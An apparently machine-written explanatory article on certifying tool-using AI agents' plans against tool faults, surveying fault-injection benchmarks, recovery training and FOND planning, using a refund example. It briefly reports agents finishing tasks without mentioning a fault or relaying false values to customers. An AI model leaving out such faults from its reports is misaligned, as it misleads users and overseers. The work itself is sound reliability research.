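# Certifying the plans of tool-using AI agents against tool failures and adversarial action effects

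## What does it mean to certify an agent's plan?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software functions, known as tools, which may do things like look up an order in a database or move money. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) describes the agent as a loop. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant memories and proposes an action. A checking step validates the proposal, then the tool runs, and the result changes both the outside world and the agent's memory before the next round begins. Some calls only read data, but others write, deploy or pay and may be irreversible. For those, Xu describes extra verification or confirmation by a person.

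Certifying an agent's plan means showing in advance that its tool calls will do what they should, even if some tools misbehave within stated limits. The ideas come from program verification and automated planning, and have only recently been applied to language models. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026 and concluded that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task.

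### Tools, states and plans

For example, a customer-service agent might have to refund a customer $40 exactly once. It has three tools. A card refund sends the money back to the card the customer paid with, a bank transfer pays the same amount into a bank account, and a ledger lookup returns the refunds on record for an order.

Reasoning about a plan requires a *state*, a description of the world that gives the values of only the variables that matter. Here those are whether the order qualifies for a refund, whether the card is still open, and *n*, the number of refunds the customer has received. At the start, *n* = 0. The *goal* is a condition on states, here *n* = 1. Each action has a *precondition*, which must hold before the call, and an *effect*, the change it makes to the state. The card refund requires a qualifying order and an open card, and it raises *n* by one. In planning theory,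 γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from action *a* in state *s*, and it is undefined wherever the precondition fails.

Work on language-model agents usually puts this information in a *tool contract*, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The postcondition is what holds after the call if the tool works. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that verifies agents' plans before they run, gives the example of a payment tool. Its precondition is a positive amount and a valid payment method, and its postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation ID. That postcondition constrains only the tool's output, so it doesn't guarantee that the money has reached an account. According to *Contract2Tool* (2026), the schema that comes with most tools describes how to call them, while a contract describes when a tool should be available and how it changes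 the state. The most direct use of a contract is to filter the agent's choice of tools. In *ToolGate* (2026), the agent can choose only among the tools whose preconditions hold in the current state.

A *plan* is the tool calls an agent commits to. The survey by Dantas and colleagues defines an agent's plan as a fixed sequence of calls, which is a *linear plan*. This definition works when every action has a single outcome, because the planner can then compute each state from the one before without waiting to observe results. A *conditional plan* chooses the next call from what the agent has observed. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent asked to cancel a flight looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, cancels if 24 hours or fewer have passed, and otherwise refuses. The airline also requires the agent to check, before cancelling, that the passenger has not already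 flown. This is a *policy rule*, a rule of the domain that every run must respect. The draft plan in the example is wrong because it skips this check.

### Valid, tested and certified

A plan is *valid* if it works when every call goes as intended. As γ is applied call by call from the initial state, each call's precondition must hold just before that call, and the final state must satisfy the goal. A plan consisting of a single card refund is valid, since *n* goes from 0 to 1.

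A plan is *robust in tests* if it has also worked in trials where some tool calls went wrong. Testers make a tool time out, say, or return garbage, and count how often the agent still finishes the job. This count measures how well the agent copes with those faults at the rates tested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that such testing cannot provide a rigorous guarantee, because testers may miss a serious failure. They also point out that extrapolating from tests assumes that conditions in use will be like those in the tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on roads like the ones it drove. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold.

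Another difficulty is that a plan may succeed in a trial by luck. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) asked language models what to do after a tool call had timed out, then replayed each decision in every hidden world consistent with what the model had seen. In one condition, 41 replays ended with the task resolved and exactly the right effect in place. Eleven of these came from retries that the evidence did not support, and succeeded only because the first attempt happened to have failed in that world. In the other worlds, the same retries produced duplicates. The other 30 came from ten justified retries, each of which succeeded in all three hidden worlds. A tester who ran only the world in which the first attempt had failed would have counted 21 successes, and could not have told the eleven lucky ones from the ten justified ones by their outcomes.

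A plan is *certified* under a fault model if, for every run the fault model allows, the specification holds. In symbols, with π for the plan, *M* for the model of the tools, *F* for the fault model and φ for the specification:

for every run *r* in Runs(π, *M*, *F*): *r* satisfies φ.

Liu and colleagues' rule for a single retry has the same form. Unless the provider guarantees that repeating the action is harmless, a retry is justified only if, in every world compatible with the observation, however unlikely, the first attempt has ended without any effect and cannot have one later.

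Validity is the special case of certification in which the fault model allows no faults and the specification is the goal. Adding faults to *F* adds runs, so a certificate for a larger fault model is stronger, and calling a plan "certified" without naming its fault model leaves out most of the claim. Because a certificate covers every run the model allows, a contradictory model that allows no runs satisfies every specification trivially. Liu and colleagues rule out a version of this by requiring at least one compatible world. When an observation contradicts the contract, the agent must reject the inconsistency and may not treat it as permission to retry.

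### The four parts of a certificate

So a certificate has four parts, and one can ask of any claimed guarantee what each of them is.

1. The *model of the tools* gives the effects and reports each tool can produce when it works.
2. The *fault model* gives what else may happen, with any limit on number or probability. A common limit is a *fault budget* *k*, the largest number of faults in one run for which the guarantee is claimed.
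3. The *specification* is the condition that every run has to meet.
4. The *proof or bound* connects the other three. A proof covers every allowed run. A statistical bound is weaker and has the form "with probability at least 1 − ε a run meets the specification", usually at some stated level of confidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the problem slightly differently, into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that supplies the proof certificate or the bound. Their world model contains both the tools and the faults. Separating the two is mostly a convenience, but it makes it easier to see when two certificates agree about the tools and the specification and differ only in the faults they cover. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to include all potential future effects that bear on the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible by allowing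 more outcomes than the real tools can produce. This is safer because a proof over too many runs still covers the real ones, whereas a proof over too few may miss the run that occurs.

*SOTERIA* shows how much a guarantee can depend on the fault model, even when that model is implicit. Its verifier checks that every possible execution trace of a plan satisfies all policy rules, and it treats any result that fits a tool's postcondition as possible. The proof doesn't cover results that violate the postcondition, so the guarantee holds only if the tools meet their contracts. He et al. abort the run when they detect a violation, reasoning that the contract is then unsound and the verification that relied on it can't be trusted.

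A proof always relies on some things that it does not establish. *Containment Verification* (2026) lists these as a "trusted base", which includes the verification software and the assumption that every real external effect passes through the interface that the proof describes. The list does not include the AI model, its training or its way of choosing actions, so the guarantee holds even if the AI model behaves badly. In the refund task, the assumption about the interface would fail if a human colleague opened a dashboard and refunded the same customer by hand. Then *n* = 2 and the customer has $80, even though every statement in the certificate is still true of the formal model.

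### Doing no harm and getting the job done

The specification "refund exactly once" combines two requirements. "Never refund twice" is a *safety* property because it forbids an event. A run that violates it does so at a definite moment, after which nothing the agent does can make the run acceptable. "Refund at least once" is a requirement of *goal achievement*. Unless the specification also sets a deadline, an unfinished run does not violate this requirement, since the refund may still come. The two requirements need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. To prove goal achievement, one has to show that the plan makes progress and eventually stops with the goal achieved.

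(Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, whatever their form. The narrower meaning is the one that matters for proofs about plans.)

An agent that does nothing is safe but useless, so evaluations need to test for both safety and task success. Dantas and colleagues define a Safe Success Rate that counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and its plan satisfied the safety property. Similarly, He and colleagues require both "utility", the intended outcome, and "conformance" to contracts and policy rules.

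*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies agents whose write requests fail in ambiguous ways. Li counts both how many times each required effect took place during the run, including effects the agent later undid, and how many instances still stand at the end. The task succeeds if the final count is right and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. It succeeds *exactly once* only if, in addition, the count during the run never exceeded the requirement. If an agent issues a second refund, then notices and reverses it, the final count is right but the run still violates the exactly-once safety property.

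### Faults, by effect and by report

A *fault* is any outcome of a tool call other than the intended one. The fault can be in the call's effect, in the tool's report, or in both. The call may have no effect, the intended effect, a different effect, or the intended effect plus another. The report may be true, an error message, or well-formed but false. Any effect can occur with any report, so the $40 refund has twelve possible outcomes, and eleven of them are faults.

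| Effect | True report | Error | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Declined"; no money moved | Timeout; no money moved | "Refunded $40"; no money moved |
| Intended | *No fault* | Timeout; the customer has $40 | "Declined"; the customer has $40 |
| Different | "Refunded $4"; the customer has $4 | Timeout; the customer has $4 | "Refunded $40"; a stranger has $40 |
| Additional | "Refunded $40 twice"; the customer has $80 | Timeout; the customer has $80 | "Refunded $40"; the customer has $80 |

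The error column contains the *loud faults*, where the agent can see that something went wrong. The false reports are *silent faults*, where the agent receives a normal-looking result and has no reason, from that result alone, to doubt it. When a report correctly describes a wrong effect, the agent at least knows what happened. Loud faults can still be hard to handle, because the agent can receive the same timeout whichever of the four effects occurred.

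Li built a sandbox of simulated services around this ambiguity. When a write request times out in the sandbox, it may never have run, it may have run but its reply was lost, it may still be in flight and take effect later, or, if it was a batch, only part of it may have run. Li calls two hidden outcomes *observation-equivalent* if the response is equally likely under both and every read returns the same result under both until the effect becomes visible. The sandbox also includes a fault that belongs in the bottom right corner of the table, in which the network delivers one request twice, the service executes it twice, and the agent sees a plain success. The table leaves out timing. A late refund counts as the intended effect once it goes through, but anyone who checks the account before then won't see it.

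The table also doesn't record causes. Any of its eleven faults may occur at random, for example because of a congested network or a bug, or may be chosen by an *adversary*, a party that picks faults to defeat the plan and may have seen the plan and the run so far. A *compromised tool* is one whose every effect and report the adversary may choose. The cause of a fault doesn't matter for a proof over all allowed runs, as long as the fault model contains every run the adversary can bring about. It can matter for a bound on probability, which requires the faults to have probabilities.

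### One refund, one error

In the customer example, the agent calls the card refund and receives an error. Stripe's guide for developers, *Advanced error handling*, describes the outcome of a request that returns a 500 server error as indeterminate, because the operation may have had side effects despite the error. If the connection drops, the client also might not know whether Stripe received or executed the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes how a retry repeats the action if the payment went through and only the response was lost.

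In Li's sandbox, a refund is naturally idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. With the tool in this example, however, each successful call sends another $40. The table below gives the final value of *n* for three simple plans, assuming any second call succeeds.

| Plan | No error | Error; refund never ran | Error; refund ran, reply lost | Error; refund still in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
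| Refund by card, then stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refund by card; on an error, repeat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Refund by card; on an error, use the bank transfer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three plans are valid, as the "no error" column shows, but none is certified for "exactly one refund", even with a fault budget of *k* = 1. The one-step plan never pays twice under these faults, so it is certified for safety but not for the goal. The blind retry, by contrast, always gets at least $40 to the customer but sometimes sends $80. Switching to the bank transfer doesn't fix this, because the first call may already have paid the customer. If the network can also deliver a request twice, the one-step plan loses its safety certificate as well.

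The agent can't choose a safe action from the error alone, because it sees the same error in all three error columns and would act the same way in each. Sending money overpays the customer in two of them, and sending none leaves the customer unpaid in the third. Choosing at random only spreads the failures across the three cases. The agent needs either more evidence or a tool with a better contract. The ledger lookup is the obvious source of evidence, but it is also a tool call with its own faults, and while a refund is still being processed, it returns the same empty record as if the refund had never run.

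## How do tools fail, and how well do agents recover?

After an error in the refund task, the right next step depends on evidence that the agent may not have. In 2026 several groups measured what language models do in such situations. They used *fault injection*, in which software between the agent and its tools breaks a chosen call and the researchers record what follows. This lets them separately measure *detection*, which is noticing that something is wrong with a tool's result, and *recovery*, which is getting the task back on course. An agent can notice a timeout and give up, or it can retry by default and finish the task without mentioning the fault.

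### Noticing a fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The benchmark runs local simulations of services such as a file system and a travel-booking site, so researchers can inspect the state an agent leaves them in. Each model attempted every task without a fault and with each of four faults. Three faults were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth was silent corruption, where the call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Each fault was set to occur once per run. With repeats, and a second prompt for one pair of models, there were 1,920 trials. Kraishan discarded those in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent hadn't called the tool set to fail, and analysed the remaining 1,694.

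In Kraishan's trials, agents treated the tool's result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly. Kraishan had another language model judge this from the agent's next message, without telling it which trials contained a fault. Its verdicts matched hand coding in 85.9% of the 92 trials checked.

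Because of these false alarms, 58.8% probably overstates how many wrong values the agents recognised. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate whether or not there is a fault, they noticed about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the errors. The three loud faults had detection rates within a percentage point of one another, although each calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result. The measure wrongly counts a fault as missed when an agent noticed it but wrote nothing about it.

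Three of the six models were reasoning models, which deliberate at length before answering. They reported problems 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates did not differ reliably between the two groups. Three pairs are too few to say much about reasoning models in general, and the clearest difference in reporting problems came from the Qwen pair.

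### Why recovery needs a fault-free baseline

Kraishan counts a run as recovered if it ends in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. Comparing it with the benchmark's own solution would attribute failures to the fault even on tasks the model can't do anyway. But models behave differently from run to run, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time (84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.7% for three of the other models). A harmless fault would therefore have a measured recovery rate of about 63%.

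| Condition | Agent reported a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. With a wrong value, the result was 2.9 points below the 63.3% baseline, which is within ordinary variation. Comparing it with 100% instead would make a wrong value seem to spoil four runs in ten.

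Agents missed 41% of the wrong values but still mostly left the services in the usual state, because this corruption changes only what the agent reads. If the ledger lookup wrongly returns a refund of $4 and the agent tells the customer that amount, the accounts are still correct, so the run counts as recovered even though the customer has false information.

It is unclear whether detecting a fault helps agents recover. They recovered about equally often whether they reported a problem (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%), but this comparison is misleading because wrong values are hard to notice and also fairly harmless to the end state. Among trials with the same type of fault, detection was associated with better recovery (odds ratio 1.51), but the association weakened to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan also controlled for which model was acting.

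### Finding another route

When a tool stays broken, the agent has to change its plan. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each fault is either loud or silent, and either affects one call or is permanent. Depending on the case, the agent should retry, switch to a substitute, or stop because no route remains. Zhu and colleagues listed every valid route in advance. Their recovery rate is the share of runs that encountered a fault in which the agent responded validly, whether or not it finished the task.

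Nine models took the test, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that warned of tool failures and described how to recover. The table gives the average recovery rate with the warning and the share of tasks that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed under each prompt. Sonnet completed 77.0% of tasks without faults or the warning.

| Fault | Average recovery, warned | Sonnet 4.6 success, not warned | Sonnet 4.6 success, warned |
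|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, one call | 81.4% | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Loud, permanent | 38.1% | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Silent, one call | 27.7% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Silent, permanent | 17.6% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

Averaged over both durations, recovery was 37 points lower for silent faults than for loud ones, even with the warning. Silent faults do much more damage in ToolMaze than in Kraishan's experiment, probably partly because later calls in ToolMaze use the outputs of earlier ones, so a false value can spread to the final action.

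Agents did best when the broken tool had a direct substitute, and worse when there was no alternative or when they had to search several interlocking routes. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with 17.9 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery. Zhu and colleagues infer that recovery is a separate ability that may need its own training. That seems plausible, but six models from four families are too few to establish a scaling law.

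*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision to switch tools in isolation. The researchers showed twelve models from 2024 and 2025 a half-finished run in which an important tool had just returned an erroneous output and a substitute was available. The models chose the substitute in 37.7% to 78.0% of the 300 cases. GPT-4o more often took another action with a tool other than the substitute, while Gemini 2.5 Flash retried the broken tool in about a quarter of cases. The benchmark also includes tasks that are impossible because the researchers removed a necessary tool. GPT-5 declined 75% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 16%, and the smallest Qwen model declined 2%.

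### Retry, switch or stop

When faults are random, a blind retry can succeed by luck, as in *RetryBench*, and a sensible retry can look like a mistake because the fault happens to persist. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing in advance which paths are open in each run. In one scenario, the original path stays open, so retrying can work. In another, it is blocked throughout, and the agent must switch to an equivalent tool. In the last, every path is blocked, and the agent should stop and escalate the problem.

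Calls to unblocked tools can also fail at random, with a 40% chance per call until the run reaches a limit on faults. Six of the nine failure types are loud and prevent the call from executing: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, authentication errors, malformed responses and changed schemas. The three silent types (partial data, stale values and factual errors) alter only what the agent sees.

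Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception was a small model on a set of only 50 airline tasks, where the apparent gain was within the noise. Strong models also did worse, with GLM-4.7 falling from 89.5% to 68.4% on telecom support and from 77.5% to 38.5% on function calling. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used the impossible scenario only in training, not in these scores, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for correctly stopping.

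Their breakdown by failure type reverses the pattern in ToolMaze. A small model, Qwen3-4B, passed between 6% and 15% of tasks under the loud faults and between 21% and 34% under the silent ones. This is probably because a silent fault in this system lets the call go through, so the database may end up correct even if the agent has misread the reply, whereas after a loud fault the agent still has to get the work done. Which kind of fault is worse therefore depends on whether the score covers the database's state, the agent's statements, or both.

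### How often do agents check?

Agents might catch more silent faults if they verified tool results. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave two models 31 mathematical problems and secretly replaced at most one tool result per trial with a plausible false one. Without a checking procedure, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100% to 72.4% correct and Claude Sonnet 5 from 100% to 81.5%. When the system made the agent reconsider its solution before accepting the answer, both models returned to 100%.

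Two other versions gave the agent an optional verifier. In one, the verifier was a fresh copy of the model that had not seen the earlier reasoning. In the other, it was a check by a different mathematical operation, such as substituting a root back into an equation. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 85% in these versions.

| Procedure | Agent checked the result | Correct when checked | Correct when not checked |
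|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reconsideration | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional different method | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

A "check" here includes recomputing the result without the verifier. Agents called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials. The optional versions did worse mainly because agents checked less often, since the checks they did make nearly always led to the right answer. That doesn't prove that more checking would have fixed the remaining failures, because agents may check mostly when an error is easy to spot. The setting also made recovery easier, because the problems were simple enough to work out without tools and each fault occurred only once, so repeating the call gave the true value. Eleven of the 55 agents in the compulsory version repeated the call.

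Simply asking an agent to check tool results may not be enough. Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling two models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Zhu and colleagues' more specific warning, which described how tools fail and what to do about it, did help.

### One step at a time, or the whole task at once?

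*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that choose each call after seeing the last result do not consistently cope better with unreliable tools than agents that plan everything at the start. It compared the two approaches with four models on about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts in databases or documents. Accuracy was similar overall, and the step-by-step agents generally used two to three times as many tokens.

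To add noise, Otani and colleagues made the tools less tolerant of imprecise requests. For example, a database no longer matched "employees" to a field called "employee_counts", or a search returned one document instead of ten. Agents that planned step by step and agents that planned the whole task lost similar amounts of accuracy, often less than five points. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception. On one set of questions, noise unexpectedly lowered its accuracy more when it planned step by step (19.0 points) than when it planned the whole task (6.5 points). It repeated an identical call in 66.9% of cases when planning step by step, compared with 13.9% when planning the whole task.

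The whole-task planner in this experiment could replan whenever a call failed, so the result doesn't show how well a fixed linear plan would do. It also gives no reason to think that whole-task planning is safe against silent faults. The noise mostly produced empty results, which the system treated as failures, but a well-formed false result would not have triggered replanning. Sun and colleagues also found a case where planning one step at a time held up better. When they added irrelevant tools to the list, GPT-5's whole-task plans lost 22.0 points of correctness, while its next-step choices lost 6.7. However, irrelevant tools aren't faults, and the whole-task planners in that test received no feedback.

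### What an average leaves out

All of these figures are averages over faults that the researchers sampled. If an experiment draws fault *f* with probability *p*(*f*), and the agent succeeds in a share *s*(*f*) of the runs with that fault, the reported success rate estimates

Σ *p*(*f*) · *s*(*f*).

The result depends on *p* as well as on the agent. In one comparison by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B passed 21.6% of tasks when 40% of calls were set to fail and 53.2% when 5% were. The timing of faults also matters. In the mathematics experiment, 96.4% of the false results came on the first tool call, so we can learn little from it about faults late in a long task.

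Averages are useful for comparing models or recovery methods under the same faults, and for finding which faults cause trouble. They can't replace a certificate, because an agent with a high average may still fail every time a particular fault occurs. If that fault occurs once in a thousand trials, it lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, but an adversary who knew about it could use it in every run. More trials would tighten the confidence bound on the average, but the bound would still apply only to faults sampled in the same way.

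A single failed trial can refute a certificate if the certificate's fault model includes the fault that occurred. A guarantee that the certificate holds has to come from the rules of the system, because no pass rate, however high, can establish one. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, for instance, no tool can suffer more than two random faults in a row, so an agent that makes up to three attempts at each call is certain to get past any loud fault if the original path is open.

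### Training agents to recover

In 2025, Vuddanti and colleagues presented PALADIN, an early attempt to train agents directly to recover from failures. They injected execution errors into recorded tool-use runs, added examples of how to recover, and trained agents on the results. Kraishan reports that the recovery rate rose from 23.75% for untrained agents to 89.86%. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues point out that PALADIN did not control whether a task could still be solved after the failure, so it did not separate the cases that call for retrying, switching and stopping.

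Later work used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) mixed normal practice runs with runs that had unclear users or faulty tools, and made these faults more frequent as the model learned to handle them. On a noisy set of retail tasks, the success rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 24.1% to 36.4%. The same kind of reinforcement learning without the added noise raised it to 31.8%, so practising with noise accounted for only 4.6 of the 12.3 points gained.

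Chen, Nguyen and colleagues combined training with a memory that the agent can consult while it works. The memory lists substitute tools, recovery rules, and estimates of how often runs recover from each type of error with each tool. Qwen3-4B improved on 402 retail tasks held out from training, with faults injected.

| Version | Success with faults |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% |
| With training only | 26.4% |
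| With memory only | 36.9% |
| With both | 40.8% |

Success without faults stayed at about 64%, so even the best version recovered less than half of the success rate lost to faults. After each task, the system also updated its memory's estimates using the benchmark's record of whether the run had succeeded, which a deployed agent might not have. The memory helped most with explicit service errors. For factual errors, the memory alone lowered the success rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, and adding training raised it to 39.8%.

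Chen, Nguyen and colleagues warn that training for persistence could encourage agents to retry too much against real services. Their system's simulated errors add to this risk because a call that times out never executes, so retrying it can't duplicate anything. In the refund task, an agent that has learned to retry after every timeout would sometimes issue the refund twice.

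## What can be guaranteed when an action has several possible outcomes?

Proving something about every run of a plan requires a list of everything each call might do. *Fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) planning includes that list in the model. A FOND problem has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state and a set of goal states. γ(*s*, *a*) is now the set of all states that action *a* may produce from *s*. The model assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. "Fully observable" means that the agent always knows the current state, so it sees what a call did before it chooses the next one.

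In each outcome set, one member is the intended outcome and the others are faults, so the sets contain the fault model. Full observability means the agent always knows the current state, so the sets can't express faults that leave it wrong or unsure about that state. They can include a refund that fails with a truthful "declined", but not one that reports success when no money moved, or one that times out and leaves the agent unsure whether the customer has the money. We therefore assume for now that the refund tools fail *cleanly*, which is to say that an error always means no money moved. A refund attempted at *n* = 0 then either leads to *n* = 1 or leaves *n* at 0, and any number of errors can occur in a row.

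### Weak, strong cyclic and strong plans

A solution to a FOND problem is usually a conditional plan that assigns an action to each state the agent may encounter. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan by what they guarantee.

| Kind of plan | Promise | Refund with clean errors |
|---|---|---|
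| Weak | At least one run reaches the goal | Refund once, then stop |
| Strong cyclic | The goal always stays reachable | Retry until it succeeds |
| Strong | Every run reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps | No such plan |

A valid plan is a weak plan because it reaches the goal when every call goes as intended. Every strong plan is also strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic plan is also weak. According to *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021), the strong plans are exactly the strong cyclic plans that can never visit the same state twice.

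### Working backwards from the goal

A planner can find a strong plan by starting at the goal and collecting the states from which success is certain.

1. Put all the goal states in a set *T*.
2. Find every state outside *T* that has an applicable action whose every outcome is in *T*. Add these states to *T* and record the action for each.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In symbols, with *G* for the set of goal states:

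*T*₀ = *G*

*T*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*ᵢ ∪ {*s* : some applicable action *a* has γ(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *T*ᵢ}.

The process ends because there are only finitely many states to add. If *T* then contains the initial state, the recorded actions form a strong plan, since every outcome of each action is a state that entered *T* in an earlier round. Otherwise, no strong plan exists, because every action available outside *T* has at least one outcome outside *T*, so some run never reaches the goal whatever the agent does.

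For example, suppose the customer's card is open and the company doesn't have their bank details. A card refund either goes through or comes back declined, in which case the bank blocks further refunds to that card. The other tools always work. The agent can ask for the bank details, and once it has them it can make a bank transfer.

| Round | States added to *T* | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
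| Start | Refunded once | None needed |
| 1 | Not refunded, bank details on file | Bank transfer |
| 2 | Not refunded, no bank details | Ask for the bank details |

The initial state enters in round 2, so there is a strong plan with two steps: ask for the details, then make the transfer. Another strong plan tries the card first and falls back on the bank if the card fails, so it takes one step if the card works and three if it doesn't. The backward computation minimises the number of steps in the worst case, so it finds the two-step plan even if the card nearly always works. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, describe their version of the procedure as correct, complete and optimal.

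Now suppose that both payment tools can return clean errors any number of times. *T* starts with the state *n* = 1. From *n* = 0, a card refund or a bank transfer may leave the customer unpaid, still in state *n* = 0, which is not in *T*. Step 2 therefore adds nothing, and the computation ends after one round, proving that no strong plan exists. Adding more payment tools wouldn't help if each of them could also fail any number of times.

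### Retrying until it succeeds

A strong cyclic plan can use an action that might not make progress, as long as none of the action's outcomes is a *dead end*, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The states to avoid aren't known at the start, so the planner begins with all states and removes the bad ones.

1. Let *C* contain every state.
2. Build a set *R*, starting with the goal states. Add a state from *C* if it has an action with at least one outcome in *R* and every outcome in *C*. Continue until *R* stops growing.
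3. If *R* is smaller than *C*, replace *C* with *R* and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

This is a nested fixpoint computation, one of the methods for strong cyclic planning listed in *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014). Step 2 ensures that some sequence of outcomes leads to the goal, and step 3 removes the states without such a sequence. Removing a state can rule out an action that previously looked acceptable, so the planner has to repeat the check.

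In the refund task, let *n* = 2 mean that the customer has received too much and no tool can take the money back. The first pass starts *R* with *n* = 1, then adds *n* = 0 because a refund from there may lead to *n* = 1 and at worst leaves the state unchanged. It never adds *n* = 2, so *C* shrinks to *n* = 0 and *n* = 1. The second pass removes nothing. The initial state is still in *C*, and the resulting strong cyclic plan is to retry the refund until it succeeds.

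If the network can also deliver one request twice, a refund from *n* = 0 can lead to *n* = 0, 1 or 2. The first pass removes *n* = 2, as before. The second pass now removes *n* = 0 as well, because the refund has an outcome outside *C*. Not even a strong cyclic plan exists any longer, however rare double delivery is.

### What fairness assumes

The retry plan still has one run that never reaches the goal, in which the tool returns an error every time. Guaranteeing success requires assuming that this run won't happen. Such an assumption is called *fairness*. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) defines and compares its two forms.

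A run is *state-action fair* if, whenever the agent takes an action *a* in a state *s* infinitely often, every outcome *s*′ in γ(*s*, *a*) results from it infinitely often. The run of endless errors isn't state-action fair, because the agent tries the refund infinitely often and it never succeeds.

*Stochastic fairness* assumes instead that each outcome has a fixed probability greater than zero, which may be unknown. The plan must then reach its goal with probability 1. The run of endless errors remains possible but has probability zero. This guarantee depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

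Aminof and colleagues prove that if the goal is only to reach one of a set of states, a plan with finite memory succeeds under one assumption exactly when it succeeds under the other, so either can be used to define strong cyclic plans. The assumptions differ when the goal concerns the order of events. Their counterexample has three states, *l*, *m* and *r*, and a single action, which leads from *l* or *r* to *m*, and from *m* to *l* or *r*. The goal is to visit *l* and be in *l* again two steps later.

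One can read *m* as "ready to call", *l* as "the call succeeded" and *r* as "the call failed". The goal is then two successes in a row. If the tool fails at random, this will happen eventually with probability 1. But a tool that alternates between success and failure never succeeds twice in a row, even though it is state-action fair, since both outcomes occur infinitely often from *m*. Stochastic fairness ensures that any finite sequence of outcomes that remains possible infinitely often will occur, while state-action fairness ensures this only for single outcomes.

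Aminof and colleagues identify three earlier papers in which researchers missed this distinction and claimed that their algorithms handled state-action fairness for such goals. The algorithms combined the planning problem with an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal, and assumed fairness in the combined system. The combined states also record some of the past, so fairness there rules out more runs than fairness in the original problem. It can rule out the alternating tool, for example. The algorithms could therefore approve plans that fail in runs that are fair in the original problem, although the method is correct for stochastic fairness.

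Even where the two notions agree, fairness sets no limit on how long success takes. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) gives the example of throwing a die until it shows a six, which has probability 1 but no upper bound on the number of throws. A real agent usually stops after a few attempts, and a plan that gives up after five errors is only a weak plan. If errors were independent and each attempt failed 10% of the time, five in a row would occur once in 100,000 tasks, but fairness does not imply independence or any particular error rate. Certifying a plan with limited retries therefore requires a probability model or a limit on the number of faults.

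The fairness assumption may also be false. If the agent's access key has expired, every retry will fail. A more detailed model would treat the expired key as a separate state, from which the agent has to obtain a new key or use another tool. Fairness is also the wrong assumption when an opponent picks the outcomes, because the opponent might rule some of them out, as Helmert and Nebel point out in *AI Planning*.

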